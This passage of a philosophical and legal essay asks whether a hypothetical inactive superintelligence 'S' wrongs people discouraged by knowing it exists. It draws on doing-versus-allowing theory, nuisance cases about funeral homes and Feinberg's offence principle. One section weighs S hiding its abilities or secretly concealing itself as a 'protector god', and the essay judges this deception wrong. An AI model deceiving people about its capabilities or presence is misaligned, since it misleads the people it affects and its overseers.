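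S could do harm just by running as it always had. This may seem strange, but Bennett accepted a similar result about Henry, who is in a sealed room full of metallic dust. If Henry keeps still for two minutes, the dust will settle, close a circuit and cause a disaster, which any movement would prevent. Quinn thought that Henry would merely allow the disaster by staying still, but on Bennett's test his part in it is positive. Bennett also had a more persuasive example, in which someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates. He has surely done her harm, so the fact that S kept still is not enough to show that it did none.

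Like the but-for test, Bennett's test goes wrong when there is a backup cause. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagined an assassin, Sassan, who shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Sassan plainly kills the victim, even though most of what he could have done would have led to the same death. Suppose S broke its promise and wrote to each of the 60 graduates to explain why her research was pointless. If the news about S would have discouraged them all anyway, Bennett's test would absurdly imply that S merely allowed their discouragement.

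Binary digits are also a doubtful measure. Bennett limited his test to movement because he had no objective way to decide, for instance, whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue". We can count digits objectively, but a person listing S's options would probably name staying silent, hiding, moving, reassuring people and shutting down. Several of these would prevent at least part of the loss, so S's silence no longer looks like one of countless ways to produce the same result.

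### Whether S's existence reaches into the region

Woollard's account in *If This Is My Body* (2013) bears more directly on interference. She distinguishes facts that are part of the sequence leading to a harm from mere background conditions. When a boulder crushes a man, its rolling downhill is part of the sequence, while the absence of a wall to protect him is normally just a condition. She calls facts that are part of the sequence "substantial", and these include positive facts, which are facts that something is the case.

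On this view, an agent does harm if an unbroken sequence of substantial facts leads from its behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim, such as her body or mind. Woollard calls this a "causal imposition", an intrusion into the victim's proper sphere. An agent merely allows harm if it is relevant to the harm only through something it did not do.

The fact that S sends no encouragement is negative, so S merely allows whatever harm follows from it. But the fact that S is running is positive, and other positive facts connect it, through the builders' announcement, to the graduates' state of mind. Together, these facts look uncomfortably like a complete sequence.

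There are two reasons to think it isn't one. Woollard's sequence has to start from the agent's behaviour, but the builders brought S into existence. She also notes that we don't typically say an agent did or allowed a harm when the sequence ran wholly through another person's independent will. The builders decided for themselves to announce S, whereas the executioner of Mary, Queen of Scots, was obeying Elizabeth I, so his will was not independent in the relevant sense.

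This matters most for Helen, the graduate who lost confidence without deciding to. The builders' choice interrupts the sequence, though none of hers does. If S had announced itself, it would be harder to deny that it had intruded on her. Even then, the intrusion might be permissible, because Woollard allows exceptions, such as the tiny vibrations that speech causes in other people's ears. A true statement about oneself seems a good candidate for another.

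*Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of Woollard's book on the subject, objects that her account seems unable to explain some clear cases of doing harm.

### Being there as a third category

Some philosophers have added a third category for cases such as removing a safety net from under someone who is falling. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call this "enabling" harm. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, though not as much as to avoid doing it. S has not removed any such protection, so this category doesn't fit it.

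S may have neither done nor allowed much of the harm. Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, considers an open gate at a railway crossing. The Emperor of Japan did not open it and could not have closed it, so his conduct is irrelevant to its being open. Woollard similarly thinks it odd to speak of doing or allowing when events would have been the same whatever the agent did.

S did not choose to be built and could not have objected beforehand. But it may now be choosing to keep running, stay nearby or remain visible. These choices are conduct, and each is relevant to the loss only to the extent that a different choice would have reduced that loss. Under the invented probabilities used earlier to measure blame, moving far away would bring 6 of the missing 60 back to research, and a public shutdown would bring back 30. A secret shutdown would bring back nobody, so continuing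 to run when no one checks whether it is running is as irrelevant to the loss as the Emperor's conduct.

The builders can't defend themselves this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a poisoner who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the one person who will drink from it. Although it is normally better to save five people than one, it seems that she would have to warn him even if that meant leaving five strangers to drown, because she would otherwise be allowing herself to have killed him. The builders' announcement was true and far less dangerous than poison. Still, if they can see the harm it has caused and could repair some of it, they have a stronger duty to act than S does.

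### Moving, reassuring and holding back

Allowing harm can be seriously wrong, especially when preventing it would be easy. Someone who could save a drowning child by throwing a life preserver has no good excuse for not doing so. People in the region could therefore accept that S has done nothing to them and still complain that it has failed to prevent harm.

They might want S to move away, much as Yudkowsky wanted to keep such minds off the local playing field. Moving would help people troubled by having S so close, but most of the discouraged graduates care about how clever S is, which distance doesn't change. It might also take S nearer to another community, whose own graduates could then become discouraged.

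Reassurance would take much less effort. S could send one message telling people that it admired their work and that their discoveries still mattered. This would break the promise, and it also raises a problem specific to self-trust. If Helen starts speaking in seminars again because S has told her that her ideas are good, she is relying on S's judgment and not her own. A colleague who read her results and found them sound would help her more. S would also have to be honest. Ruth wants to know whether S has already worked out how life began, and if it has, the truth would make her feel worse.

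S could instead leave some questions alone. If it never worked on the origin of life, Ruth could still be the first to understand it. But S would lose whatever it would have gained from studying the subject, and people outside the region would lose results they might have used. Ruth would also need good evidence that S had held back. Even then, she might feel that she was first only because S had chosen not to compete.

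Pretending to have a limitation would be worse than having none. Tegmark (2017) remarks in *Life 3.0* that machines that deliberately dumb themselves down to talk with people are arguably tricking them. If S hid its abilities to make people feel better, it would be deceiving them about the abilities they were comparing with their own.

How much S should give up also depends on what sort of thing it is. Woollard thinks that a person who must use her body or belongings for someone else's sake suffers an imposition too. This is why people may often refuse to prevent a harm when preventing it would require a great sacrifice. It is unclear whether S has this excuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, but that arguments based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine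 without subjective experience. If S has no experiences, its duty not to do harm could be as strict as a person's, while its excuse for allowing harm could be much weaker.

### Tegmark's hidden protector

The most thorough remedy would be for the superintelligence to hide, because people cannot lose heart over something they have never heard of. In the "protector god" scenario that Conn summarises, it hides well enough that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs to compare this scenario with two others. A "zookeeper" looks after people's bodies and safety, and a "benevolent dictator" aims for education and fun. The protector god gives priority to meaning and purpose, which the discouraged graduates have lost.

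S could no longer do this without deceiving people. Everyone in the region already knows about S, so it would have to make them believe that it was gone or had never been there. Keeping S secret from the start would have been easier, since silence might have been enough. But a journalist would eventually have asked whether anyone had built such a mind, and the builders would have had to refuse to answer or lie.

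The protector god also intervenes secretly, which creates another problem for self-trust. A chemist in its world who discovers a medicine can't be sure she did it without help. If she never suspects anything, her confidence may be mistaken. If she believes in the hidden protector, she has reason to doubt all her successes. A chemist who lives near S at least knows that her discoveries are her own.

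People in the region would therefore have to want their confidence back enough to accept being deceived about whether it was justified. Some might, but it would be strange to say that S wrongs them by being honest.

### If only the outcome counts

Consequentialists reject the distinction S has been relying on. They hold that an act is permissible only if no available alternative would have better consequences (Kagan 1982, *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*). On this view, the agent's well-being counts only as much as anyone else's, and there is no limit to the sacrifice morality can require. In his later book, Kagan argued that nobody can defend a coherent constraint against harming.

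To see what this would mean for S, we can give each recovered research career a value of 5 and subtract the losses to S that we invented earlier. The message could bring back 50 of the 60 missing careers.

| What S could do | Careers recovered per 1,000 graduates | Cost to S | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move much further away | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| Shut down while inspectors watch | 30 | 90 | 60 |
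| Send one reassuring message | 50 | 10 | 240 |

On these figures, S ought to send the message, even though it promised not to. A consequentialist would also count the damage from breaking the promise, since people might never trust S again. If that damage came to more than 180, the public shutdown would be the best option, and S would have a duty to end its existence so that 30 more of every 1,000 graduates could enjoy research. If each career were worth only 3, the shutdown would bring no net gain, and moving would do slightly more harm than good. None of these sums depends on whether S did the harm or allowed it.

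The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* gives a reason to think this is how it should be. Wilfred is about to die in an avalanche. He cares about losing his life and his family, and has no reason to prefer an avalanche that a bystander failed to save him from over one that a bystander caused. The essay's challenge is to explain why the difference should matter to morality if it doesn't matter to the victim. Ruth could say the same about her career, which is lost whether S took it from her or let her lose it.

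For morale harm, though, the victim sometimes does have a reason to care how the harm came about. If Helen learned that S had spent years planting doubts in her mind, she could stop trusting them, because they would be evidence about S's aims and not about her ability. She can't dismiss them so easily if they are her own response to the news. But this shows only that knowing the difference can be useful to her, not that doing harm is worse in itself.

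Like Kagan, Bennett thought the distinction had no moral significance, even though he had worked hard to define it. Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* sets out the argument. An agent does harm when few of the ways they could have moved would have led to it, and allows harm when most of them would have. That difference in numbers doesn't make the agent's conduct worse, so doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Bennett thought that doing harm usually seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. Anyone can avoid opening a gate, for example, but closing one may require sprinting or hurting one's back. By 1983 he had begun to wonder whether his test captured the distinction other people had in mind, but he still thought it didn't matter morally.

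Woollard replies that the numbers matter because they affect how much freedom a duty leaves the agent. A duty not to send discouraging letters would leave S free to do almost anything else, whereas a duty to keep its neighbours hopeful would confine it to the 1 in 10¹²⁰ of its possible messages that work. This is a good reason to make the duty to help weaker than the duty not to harm, but not to ignore the size of the loss. If one harmless act by S could restore 50 careers, most defenders of the doctrine would probably want S to justify refusing.

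### When silence breaks an agreement

S can answer that it promised to stay silent, but a different agreement could have made silence wrong. Foot recognises that a right to goods or services can depend on a promise. She also observes that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Similarly, Bennett notes that when a houseplant dies of drought, whether we say that somebody killed it depends largely on whether it was that person's job to water it.

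Suppose S had also agreed to tell inspectors once a year which scientific questions it had left alone, so that they could publish the list in the region. S would no longer be strictly inactive, but it would be speaking only because the region had asked it to. Ruth could choose a question from the list and spend ten years on it. If S then stopped reporting, it would be behaving exactly as the inactive S does now, but it would also be breaking its word, and Ruth could hold it responsible if she lost heart as a result.

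Her claim would be weaker if S had supplied the lists without agreeing to do so. Woollard describes villagers who live on the interest from a stranger's bank account. If the stranger takes his money back, he merely allows them to suffer, although he may owe them some notice once they have come to rely on it. S might likewise owe Ruth a year's warning, but not the list.

The region would have to word such an agreement carefully. Requiring S to keep up morale would bring back the meddling that the original promise ruled out. If the agreement instead required S to publish a list, S would only have to report on itself, and inspectors could check whether it had.

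## Nuisance law: neighbours depressed by what stands next door

Without such an agreement, S's neighbours can rely only on the general duties that neighbours owe one another. Judges have argued about these duties for centuries in cases of private nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a neighbour's use and enjoyment of land. In some American cases, judges stopped a business from opening because the people next door would find it depressing to know what went on inside.

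### What nuisance law protects

In *Adkins v. Thomas Solvent Co* (1992), the Michigan Supreme Court took its definition of nuisance from a standard summary of American law. The person complaining must have rights in the land and suffer significant harm. The defendant's conduct must be the legal cause of the interference, which must be either intentional and unreasonable or the result of negligent, reckless or abnormally dangerous conduct. Nothing has to cross the boundary physically, and disturbing an occupier's peace of mind can be enough. Even a useful business can be a nuisance if the interference it causes is unreasonable.

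This might encourage Helen, the graduate who lost confidence without ever deciding to, but nuisance is a wrong to her enjoyment of land, not to her mind. In *Hunter and Others v. Canary Wharf Ltd* (1997), heard by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Goff quoted a legal scholar's example of a sulphurous chimney. In that example, the chimney is a nuisance because it stops householders from relaxing in their gardens, not because it makes them cough. O'Hanlon (1997) explained in *Law Report* that only people with a right to exclusive possession of land can sue. Helen could sue as a tenant, but a pupil living with her parents could not, even though her whole career is ahead of her.

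So nobody could simply sue S in nuisance for a loss of ambition. The cases are still a useful analogy, with the region in place of the home, because the judges had to decide which feelings about a neighbour people must put up with.

### A funeral home without funerals

The closest parallel is the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Powell v. Taylor* (1954). Six residents of Gurdon sued to stop two neighbours from turning a house into a combined home and undertaking parlour. They had already offered to repay what the defendants had spent. The trial judge ruled against the residents because the neighbourhood was not exclusively residential, but the Supreme Court reversed.

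Justice George Rose Smith explained for the majority that the law had changed. Until about 1900, people could generally use their property as they liked unless they offended their neighbours' physical senses, for example by opening a slaughterhouse or a livery stable. In 1952 the Supreme Court of Louisiana reviewed recent decisions from 22 states and found that 19 kept funeral homes out of residential areas, while three held to the older view. Without finding funeral homes physically offensive, courts in those 19 states reasoned that a "continuous suggestion of death and dead bodies" tends to destroy the comfort and repose that people want from a home.

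The residents' evidence was mostly about their feelings and plans. One man, whose wife had once had a mental illness, said the family would have to move away. The owner of some vacant lots said he would no longer build a house there. Other witnesses had no objection, and the trial judge found that property values would not fall, but the majority gave more weight to the residential character of the area.

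In dissent, Justice Minor Millwee added facts that the majority had left out. The owners did not plan to hold funerals there or run noisy ambulances. No smells would escape, and the residents had not shown that they would see anyone carrying bodies in or out. The building would also make the street prettier. The neighbours would therefore be reacting mainly to their knowledge of the work inside, which comes very close to an awareness-only effect.

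Millwee thought this was far too little. He wrote that other courts had protected exclusively residential districts, but this district had a hospital, a service station and a boat factory within two blocks. He agreed with the trial judge that a court should not stop a lawful business before it opens unless the business is certain to be a nuisance. In an earlier case about a cemetery, the same court had refused to intervene over unpleasant reminders of death. He also worried about the scores of undertakers already working in residential parts of small towns.

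Four years later, Millwee wrote the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Howard v. Etchieson* (1958), which followed *Powell* and stopped a funeral home in Blytheville. He may not have changed his mind, since the Blytheville district was exclusively residential and nobody disputed the evidence that the funeral home would lower house prices and depress its neighbours.

### Ordinary people, quiet districts and early objections

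The courts protected only some of the neighbours who felt gloomy, depending on how the funeral home would affect people of ordinary sensibilities, what kind of district it was in, and whether the neighbours had objected in time.

In *Williams v. Montgomery* (1939), the Mississippi Supreme Court used the "average normal person" as its standard. The neighbours had protested as soon as they learned of the plan for a funeral home, but the owners went ahead and spent more than $25,000. The court ruled for the neighbours even though some witnesses said a funeral home did not depress them. It added that people in depressing surroundings become less able to resist life's misfortunes, including disease.

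That comes closer to morale harm than anything else in these cases, because it concerns a lasting loss of resilience rather than brief sadness. But the judges called it psychological without citing any research. The Mississippi neighbours also had much more to endure than knowing what was next door. The nearest lived about 45 feet away, and they complained of smells, slamming doors, funeral singing and caskets on display.

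In *Rockenbach v. Apostle* (1951), the Michigan Supreme Court considered some neighbours' objections to a planned funeral home. "Every time you see a body you think of yourself," one testified. Three funeral directors testified that the work did not depress them. The court believed the neighbours and ruled against the project, even though the city council had consented to it.

The funeral directors' evidence still deserves some weight in the case of S. The directors may have been unusually tough, or they may have got used to death. If people get used to S in the same way, its effect on ambition could fade without anyone moving S.

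The Michigan judges considered thoughts as well as sights, quoting an earlier decision, *Saier v. Joy*, that listed the thought that the dead "are or may be" in the house next door among the causes of depression. Neighbours could presumably have that thought when the house was empty, just as graduates could lose heart over a superintelligence that had secretly shut down. The same passage counted neighbours' dread of catching diseases, while admitting that this fear was not well founded.

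Neighbours had to act before the business was established. The Mississippi judges expressly left open how they would rule on a funeral home that had stood unchallenged for years.

### When the neighbours lost

In *Fentress v. Sicard* (1930), the trial judge stopped a mortuary because it would bring discomfort and "depression of spirit" to everyone living within sight of it. The Arkansas Supreme Court did not deny that people would feel this way, but it reversed the decision because the district had changed. Drug stores, filling stations and groceries had already moved in, and the mortuary would probably make the surrounding land more valuable for business.

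In *Mitchell Funeral Home v. Bearden* (1974), the Arkansas Supreme Court gave property values more prominence, saying that the effect on them appeared to be "the critical factor". This is hard to reconcile with *Powell*, in which the residents won even though the trial judge found that prices would not fall. Prices are useful partly because they give a court some evidence besides what the neighbours say about their feelings. The region's career figures are rougher evidence.

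*Mitchell* also shows that people who accept one reminder of death need not accept another. The residents won even though they had all built their houses after a cemetery opened nearby, with its entrance about 600 feet from the proposed funeral home. By the same reasoning, people in a region who tolerate chess programs and famous foreign universities could still object to S.

The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Miller-Elston Mortuary et al v. Paal et al* (1977) is less helpful to S's critics. Joseph Elston, a Black funeral director in Little Rock, wanted to move his business into a vacant Masonic lodge in a mostly Black neighbourhood. The trial judge found that the objectors had proved almost none of their points. Only two witnesses had mentioned the reminder of death, and the one who would live very near the business had bought his property knowing about the plan.

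The trial judge still stopped the move because of evidence from a city official, who thought a Black funeral home might discourage white people from moving in and encourage others to leave. The Supreme Court reversed this too. It held that a court could not weigh "long-range and intangible sociological consequences" in a nuisance case, whether or not the official was right.

A fall in the number of scientists over five years is also a long-range social consequence. If each graduate's own loss is too slight to count, the decline in the region's research culture would not make it count. The case also gives reason for caution about treating neighbours' reactions as a measure of wrongdoing, since people can leave a street because of prejudice. Discouragement about S need not come from prejudice, but a court would have to examine why the number of scientists fell to find out whether it did.

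### A tower and a viewing platform

English judges have been less willing to protect people from what stands next door. The residents in *Hunter* complained that Canary Wharf Tower, nearly 250 metres high and clad in stainless steel, had spoiled their television reception, but they lost. Lord Goff explained that a new building may ruin a neighbour's view, and generally may block air and light, without being a nuisance. A nuisance requires more than the building's "mere presence", and usually something such as noise, dirt or fumes has to come from the defendant's land. He noted that a German court had reached the same result about a nine-storey hospital.

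Nothing comes from S, and unlike the tower, it does not get in the way of anything. Lord Goff allowed that an activity can occasionally be offensive enough to be a nuisance in itself, and gave the example of prostitutes and their clients entering and leaving a building. But he thought such cases must be relatively rare, and the neighbours in his example were objecting to something they could see.

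Critics of S can find more support in a dispute about the Tate Modern art gallery in London. Its viewing platform attracted 500,000 to 600,000 visitors a year. Many looked into nearby flats with glass walls, and some took photographs. The UK Supreme Court (2023) ruled for the owners of the flats by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt compared the owners' situation to "being on display in a zoo" (quoted in 5RB's *Supreme Court win for flat owners in Fearn v Tate*, 2023).

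The majority asked whether an ordinary person would find the interference substantial and, if so, whether the defendant was doing anything more than making a common and ordinary use of its land. It held that a public viewing platform was not an ordinary use, even for a gallery in a crowded city. The platform's benefit to the public could affect the remedy but not defeat the claim.

Running a superintelligence is not an ordinary use of land either, at least while S is the only one, but that answers only the second question. The owners of the flats won because visitors were constantly looking in, and the judges accepted that people cannot complain merely because another building overlooks them. Knowing that a cleverer mind exists nearby is much more like having a tall building nearby than like having visitors constantly looking in.

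It would be different if S watched people. Even while inactive, it could study satellite pictures of their gardens. If it did so all day and they knew, they would have a complaint like the flat owners'. But the complaint would be about being watched, and S could meet it by looking elsewhere while remaining just as intelligent.

The judges also disagreed about how much people should do to protect themselves. The minority thought the owners could reasonably have used blinds or curtains. The majority held that this put the burden on the wrong people, because the Tate was using its land abnormally. A head teacher who tells discouraged pupils to stop comparing themselves with S is likewise asking the people affected to protect themselves. That may be good advice even if the pupils have no duty to follow it.

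Both opinions rest on an idea of fairness between neighbours. Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court restates principles of private nuisance* (2023) explains that people cannot demand from a neighbour what they would not let the neighbour demand from them. Suppose the region borders a poor farming country whose young people have lost heart because they know about the region's universities. Few people in the region would agree to close their universities. Those who refuse need to explain why S owes them more than they owe the farmers. They might answer that a farmer's daughter can move to the region and become a professor, while no graduate can become S. That difference is real, but it concerns how hard the gap is to close, and S is not keeping it open.

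### Fears that are false

The homeowners in *Adkins* lived more than 2,000 feet from a company that had allegedly let solvents leak into the groundwater. Experts for both sides agreed that the contamination had not reached the homeowners' land and never would. Publicity about it had still lowered the value of their houses, and 22 of them wanted compensation for that loss alone. A majority of the court refused, because unfounded fear among buyers was not a significant interference with anyone's use of land.

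One dissenting judge in *Adkins v Thomas Solvent Co* (Cetient) argued that a jury could hold the company liable if its misconduct was one cause of the fall in prices, even though buyers' mistakes had also contributed. This reasoning depends on the company having done something wrong, such as leaking chemicals, and S has leaked nothing.

The later case *Robarge v. Tecumseh Products Co* (2011) suggests that much depends on whether something reaches the land. The owners alleged that contaminated groundwater had touched their soil (opinion on Justia, 2011), and a Michigan appeal court reversed a dismissal that had relied on *Adkins* (ELR, 2011).

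Daniel's belief that S would soon publish all the answers was unfounded too. Suppose a foundation's directors make the same mistake and cancel a competent chemist's grant. Like the homeowners, she has lost money because of other people's false belief about a danger that never reached her. If *Adkins* is right, she has no claim against S.

Ruth's claim is harder to dismiss, because she was right that S may already understand how life began. The homeowners also made no claim about their own fears, so the majority did not have to decide how much weight to give a person's own distress. In *Saier*, the same state's highest court had counted even a mistaken dread of disease when the neighbours felt it themselves. Both kinds of case help Ruth a little, but she still faces the difficulty that her loss is not about land and that S did nothing to cause it.

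### The rival schoolmaster

A person can suffer a real loss without having a right to complain about it. In *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, an English case from the early eighteenth century, a man fired guns from his own land to frighten wild ducks away from his neighbour's decoy pond. The neighbour, who made a living from the pond, sued and won. Chief Justice Holt compared the case to a rivalry between schools, where a man may open a school beside an existing one even if he draws its pupils away, but may not shoot at them to scare them off.

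Lawyers call the first schoolmaster's loss *damnum absque injuria*, or damage without a legal wrong. The majority in *Adkins* used the same phrase for the fall in house prices. In both cases, whether someone has done wrong does not depend on the size of the loss. Even if the first schoolmaster has to close his school and never teaches again, he has no claim against a rival who only taught well.

John Stuart Mill made the same point about competition in general in *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever wins a post or passes a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thought society should not recognise a right to be free of that disappointment, unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. He argued that everyone does better when people can pursue their aims without worrying about the feelings of those they beat.

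S has done less than a competitor does. It has not frightened anyone away or even opened a rival school. People only know that it is better than they are, as the discouraged amateur knew the great pianist was.

Mill's reason is harder to apply here. Competition hurts the losers, but it gives pupils better teachers and customers cheaper bread. The region gets nothing from S, so no benefit to her neighbours can justify Ruth's disappointment. The defence of S has to rest on the simpler point that S took nothing that belonged to her. She still has her right to study the origin of life, and she never had a right to be the first to understand it.

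### Whether bare knowledge can ground a complaint

The funeral-home cases are about homes, but Feinberg asked whether the idea behind nuisance could justify a wider set of laws, including criminal ones, against conduct that offends people without harming them. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) describes Feinberg's examples, in which passengers on a public bus eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. The other passengers are unharmed, but they cannot easily leave or think about anything else. Feinberg wrote that such behaviour "commandeers one's attention from the outside", much as a foul smell or a piercing noise does.

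This gives the state a reason to intervene, but not always a sufficient one. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) explains that Feinberg weighed how strongly and widely people feel the offence, and how easily they can avoid it, against the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its general usefulness, and whether the person could do it elsewhere. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense*, he thought any punishment should be light, on the scale of a parking ticket.

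Avoidability favours the neighbours of S, the inactive superintelligence, because they can't stop knowing about it. But the importance of the conduct favours S, because the neighbours object to its existing at all, and shutting it down would be a far heavier penalty than a small fine.

But the bus passengers can see and smell what offends them. Feinberg (1988), in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, concluded that nuisance was an inadequate model for what he called profound offences, some of which upset people who have witnessed nothing. He used "bare knowledge" to mean knowing that something is so without perceiving it.

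Suppose a man is outraged to learn that the couple next door do something he considers depraved behind closed curtains. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes Feinberg's dilemma for anyone who wants to punish them. The man might say that the couple have offended him, but they have not forced anything on his attention, and he explains his upset by how wrong their conduct is, not by what it does to him. His complaint then depends on the idea that the state may ban conduct simply because it is immoral. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, calls this view legal moralism and notes that the judge Patrick Devlin defended it in 1958. Liberals such as Feinberg reject it, so on their view the man has no good argument.

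Hart reached a similar conclusion in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) by a different argument. Almost anything people do in private will distress someone. If the law protected us from the distress of merely knowing that others act in ways we think wrong, we would be free to do only what nobody minded. Hart thought that nobody who values individual liberty could accept a right to such protection.

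The hardest case for this view may be the neo-Nazi march planned for Skokie, a suburb of Chicago, in 1977. The leader chose Skokie because hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived there. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, argues that the survivors would have suffered even at home with the curtains drawn, because they would have known that neo-Nazis were marching nearby. He argues that some pain is too immediate for anyone to choose, and so rejects the legal scholar C. E. Baker's view that listeners ultimately decide how they respond to speech.

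American courts allowed the march. Even if the courts were wrong, the survivors were complaining about a deliberate insult to particular people, and S has not insulted anyone or picked its neighbours as targets. A graduate who found S's promise to leave humanity alone condescending would have a slightly better comparison, but she would be objecting to what S said, not to its existence.

Jeremy Waldron went further than Hart in *Mill and the Value of Moral Distress* (1987). He argued that Mill would have welcomed some of the distress people feel at others' ways of life, because it shows that somebody has challenged their convictions, and people who are never challenged stop thinking about why they believe what they do. Waldron did not consider all such distress healthy. He later defended laws against hate speech, which he saw as protecting people's standing as equals, a defence Cohen-Almagor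 discusses.

News of S could challenge people in this useful way. People at a university that had always rewarded being first might ask what research is for and find a better answer. But unlike moral distress, which makes people argue, discouragement often makes them stop. Helen has gone quiet in seminars without developing a new view of science, and it would be glib to tell her that this is good for her.

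### How discouragement differs from offence

Feinberg's dilemma applies to people who think somebody has behaved badly. Under the definition Cohen-Almagor takes from him, people are offended when they dislike their state of mind, believe someone else's wrongful conduct caused it, and resent that person for it. The graduate who left science in protest fits this description, because she thinks people had no right to build S. If she wants the state to shut S down merely because building it was wrong, she is relying on legal moralism.

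Ruth dislikes her state of mind, but she is not offended by S. She doesn't think it has done wrong and may even admire it. Her complaint avoids the dilemma because she is not asking anyone to enforce her morality. It also avoids Hart's argument in its original form, which was about distress at conduct that people think is wrong.

This escape creates a problem for Ruth. Simester and von Hirsch imagine a man who wears a bright orange tie. Someone who can't stand orange may be truly upset, but the wearer has done nothing wrong unless there is a further reason to object, such as his wearing it to insult people at a St Patrick's Day ball. By admitting that S has done no wrong, Ruth gives up the kind of reason that would turn her unhappiness into a complaint against it.

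Simester and von Hirsch allow that people who must live closely together may owe each other extra consideration. On a submarine at sea for three months, the man should perhaps leave his tie in his locker. S and the region will be neighbours for much longer, so S may owe its neighbours more tact than a stranger would. But S cannot put aside its intelligence the way the man can take off his tie, because it would have to become a different kind of mind or pretend to be one.

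Ruth might say that she has suffered harm, which is more serious than offence. This description seems right. Simpson points out that people can suffer harm without noticing it but cannot be offended without feeling offended. Helen says she hardly thinks about S, so she can't be offended by it, but she may have lost her career because of it. However, Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Helen's interests have suffered, but she would still have to show that S wronged her.

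Simpson also separates "raw" offence, which strikes people at once, from "processed" offence, which depends on how they interpret what happened. A foul smell is raw because it is unpleasant almost anywhere, while an insult is processed because it hurts only people who understand it as one. Discouragement about S must be processed, because nobody in the region has encountered anything from S that could affect them at once. People have to think about what its abilities mean for their own lives, even if, like Helen, they hardly notice doing so.

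Simpson argues that when the law recognises people's offence, it encourages them to treat the feeling as important, and so produces more of it. He admits that he has no direct evidence for this, but it is plausible, and the danger seems at least as great for discouragement. If a court ruled that S's existence injures everyone who hoped to make a discovery, pupils would hear about the ruling from their teachers, and some who had never minded being outdone would come to think that they should.

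### Applying the tests to S

People lived in the region before S existed, which would help them in Arkansas. It would matter less in England, where *Hunter* repeats the rule that someone who moves next to a nuisance can still complain about it. Tanfield Chambers' *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* also notes that it does not matter who was there first.

The American courts were more interested in whether neighbours objected early. The builders constructed S in public, so people in the region could have protested before it was finished. If they said nothing for five years, their situation would be one the Mississippi judges declined to consider. Ruth might fairly reply that she was still at school at the time and could not be expected to object to a threat to a career she had not yet chosen.

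In *Powell* and *Howard*, the courts kept funeral homes from entering neighbourhoods set apart for homes. The region is also set apart, for human government, which seems to be the critics' best point, but S has not entered it. In *Rockenbach*, shops had come up to the edge of the protected blocks, and the judges said that business had reached the district without entering it. They meant that the blocks were still residential, but the same distinction shows that a boundary gives the people inside it control over what comes in, not over what exists on the other side.

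The region could also lose its special character through its own residents' choices. If its schools use AI tutors and its laboratories are trying to build a smaller version of S, it begins to resemble the changing district in *Fentress*. A judge might reasonably ask why people who welcome machine intelligence at work should have a right not to know that it exists across the border.

The remaining test is how an ordinarily resilient person would react. The people who gave up are 30 percent of would-be researchers but only 6 percent of all graduates. Objectors do not need a majority of witnesses, since they won in *Powell* and *Williams* even though some neighbours did not mind the funeral home. But the judges in those cases felt sure that constant reminders of death depress nearly everyone, and it is much less certain that being less clever than something else does.

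The limited evidence from game designers and Go players suggests a mild reaction. An ordinary person might feel briefly discouraged on hearing about S and go back to work the next morning. If so, the interference is not substantial, however unusual S is.

Critics could answer that scientists are the right comparison, just as judges consider a home's actual surroundings. Among scientists, the wish to discover something first is normal, and 30 percent is a lot. The ordinary-person test does not settle which comparison is right, because someone must first decide who counts as ordinary. But even among would-be researchers, most were not put off. The wish to be the first anywhere to discover something also resembles an unusually delicate use of land, which nuisance law does not generally protect against a neighbour's ordinary activities. The majority in the Tate case refused to hold the owners'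 glass walls against them because the gallery's activity was so abnormal. That reasoning helps Ruth only if S is doing something that intrudes on her, as the visitors' staring intruded on the owners.

Unlike a funeral home, S also sends out nothing that could remind people of it. The Arkansas judges worried about a continuous suggestion of death, which hearses and deliveries could renew every day. If people in the region hear about S every morning, it is because their newspapers, teachers and friends keep mentioning it.

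Finally, the defendants in the funeral-home cases were the people who chose the site and meant to run the business, not the building itself. The builders of S are the closest equivalent, because they decided what to build, where to put it and when to tell the neighbours. If the region had gone to court early in construction, a judge could have asked them to choose a more remote site, though this would not have helped Ruth.

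## Emotional-distress claims and harm from perceived risk

An emotional-distress claim, which is a lawsuit for mental suffering, seems to fit Helen's loss of trust in her own mind better than a nuisance claim, which protects the enjoyment of land. One kind of emotional-distress claim covers suffering that the defendant caused intentionally or recklessly, and the other covers suffering caused by carelessness. Several people have brought such claims after learning an unwelcome fact, much as people in the region learned about S.

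### Distress caused on purpose

American courts generally allow a claim for intentional or reckless infliction of emotional distress only if the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, the defendant meant to cause severe distress or recklessly ignored the danger of causing it, and the victim suffered severe distress as a result. Gray's *Wilkinson v Downton* dates a similar English claim to 1897.

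The UK Supreme Court restated the English rules in 2015, in a dispute about a father's autobiography. The claim has a conduct element, a mental element and a consequence element. The conduct must be directed at the person suing and have no justification or reasonable excuse. According to Fieldfisher's *Book injunction lifted*, the consequence must be physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

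The Court of Appeal had temporarily stopped the father from publishing the book because it might harm his son, but the Supreme Court let him go ahead. 5RB's *MLA v OPO* explains that publishing a book to the general public was not conduct directed towards the son, and that the father was proposing to tell the truth, which the law strongly protects. Dedicating the book to his son did not mean he intended the boy to read it.

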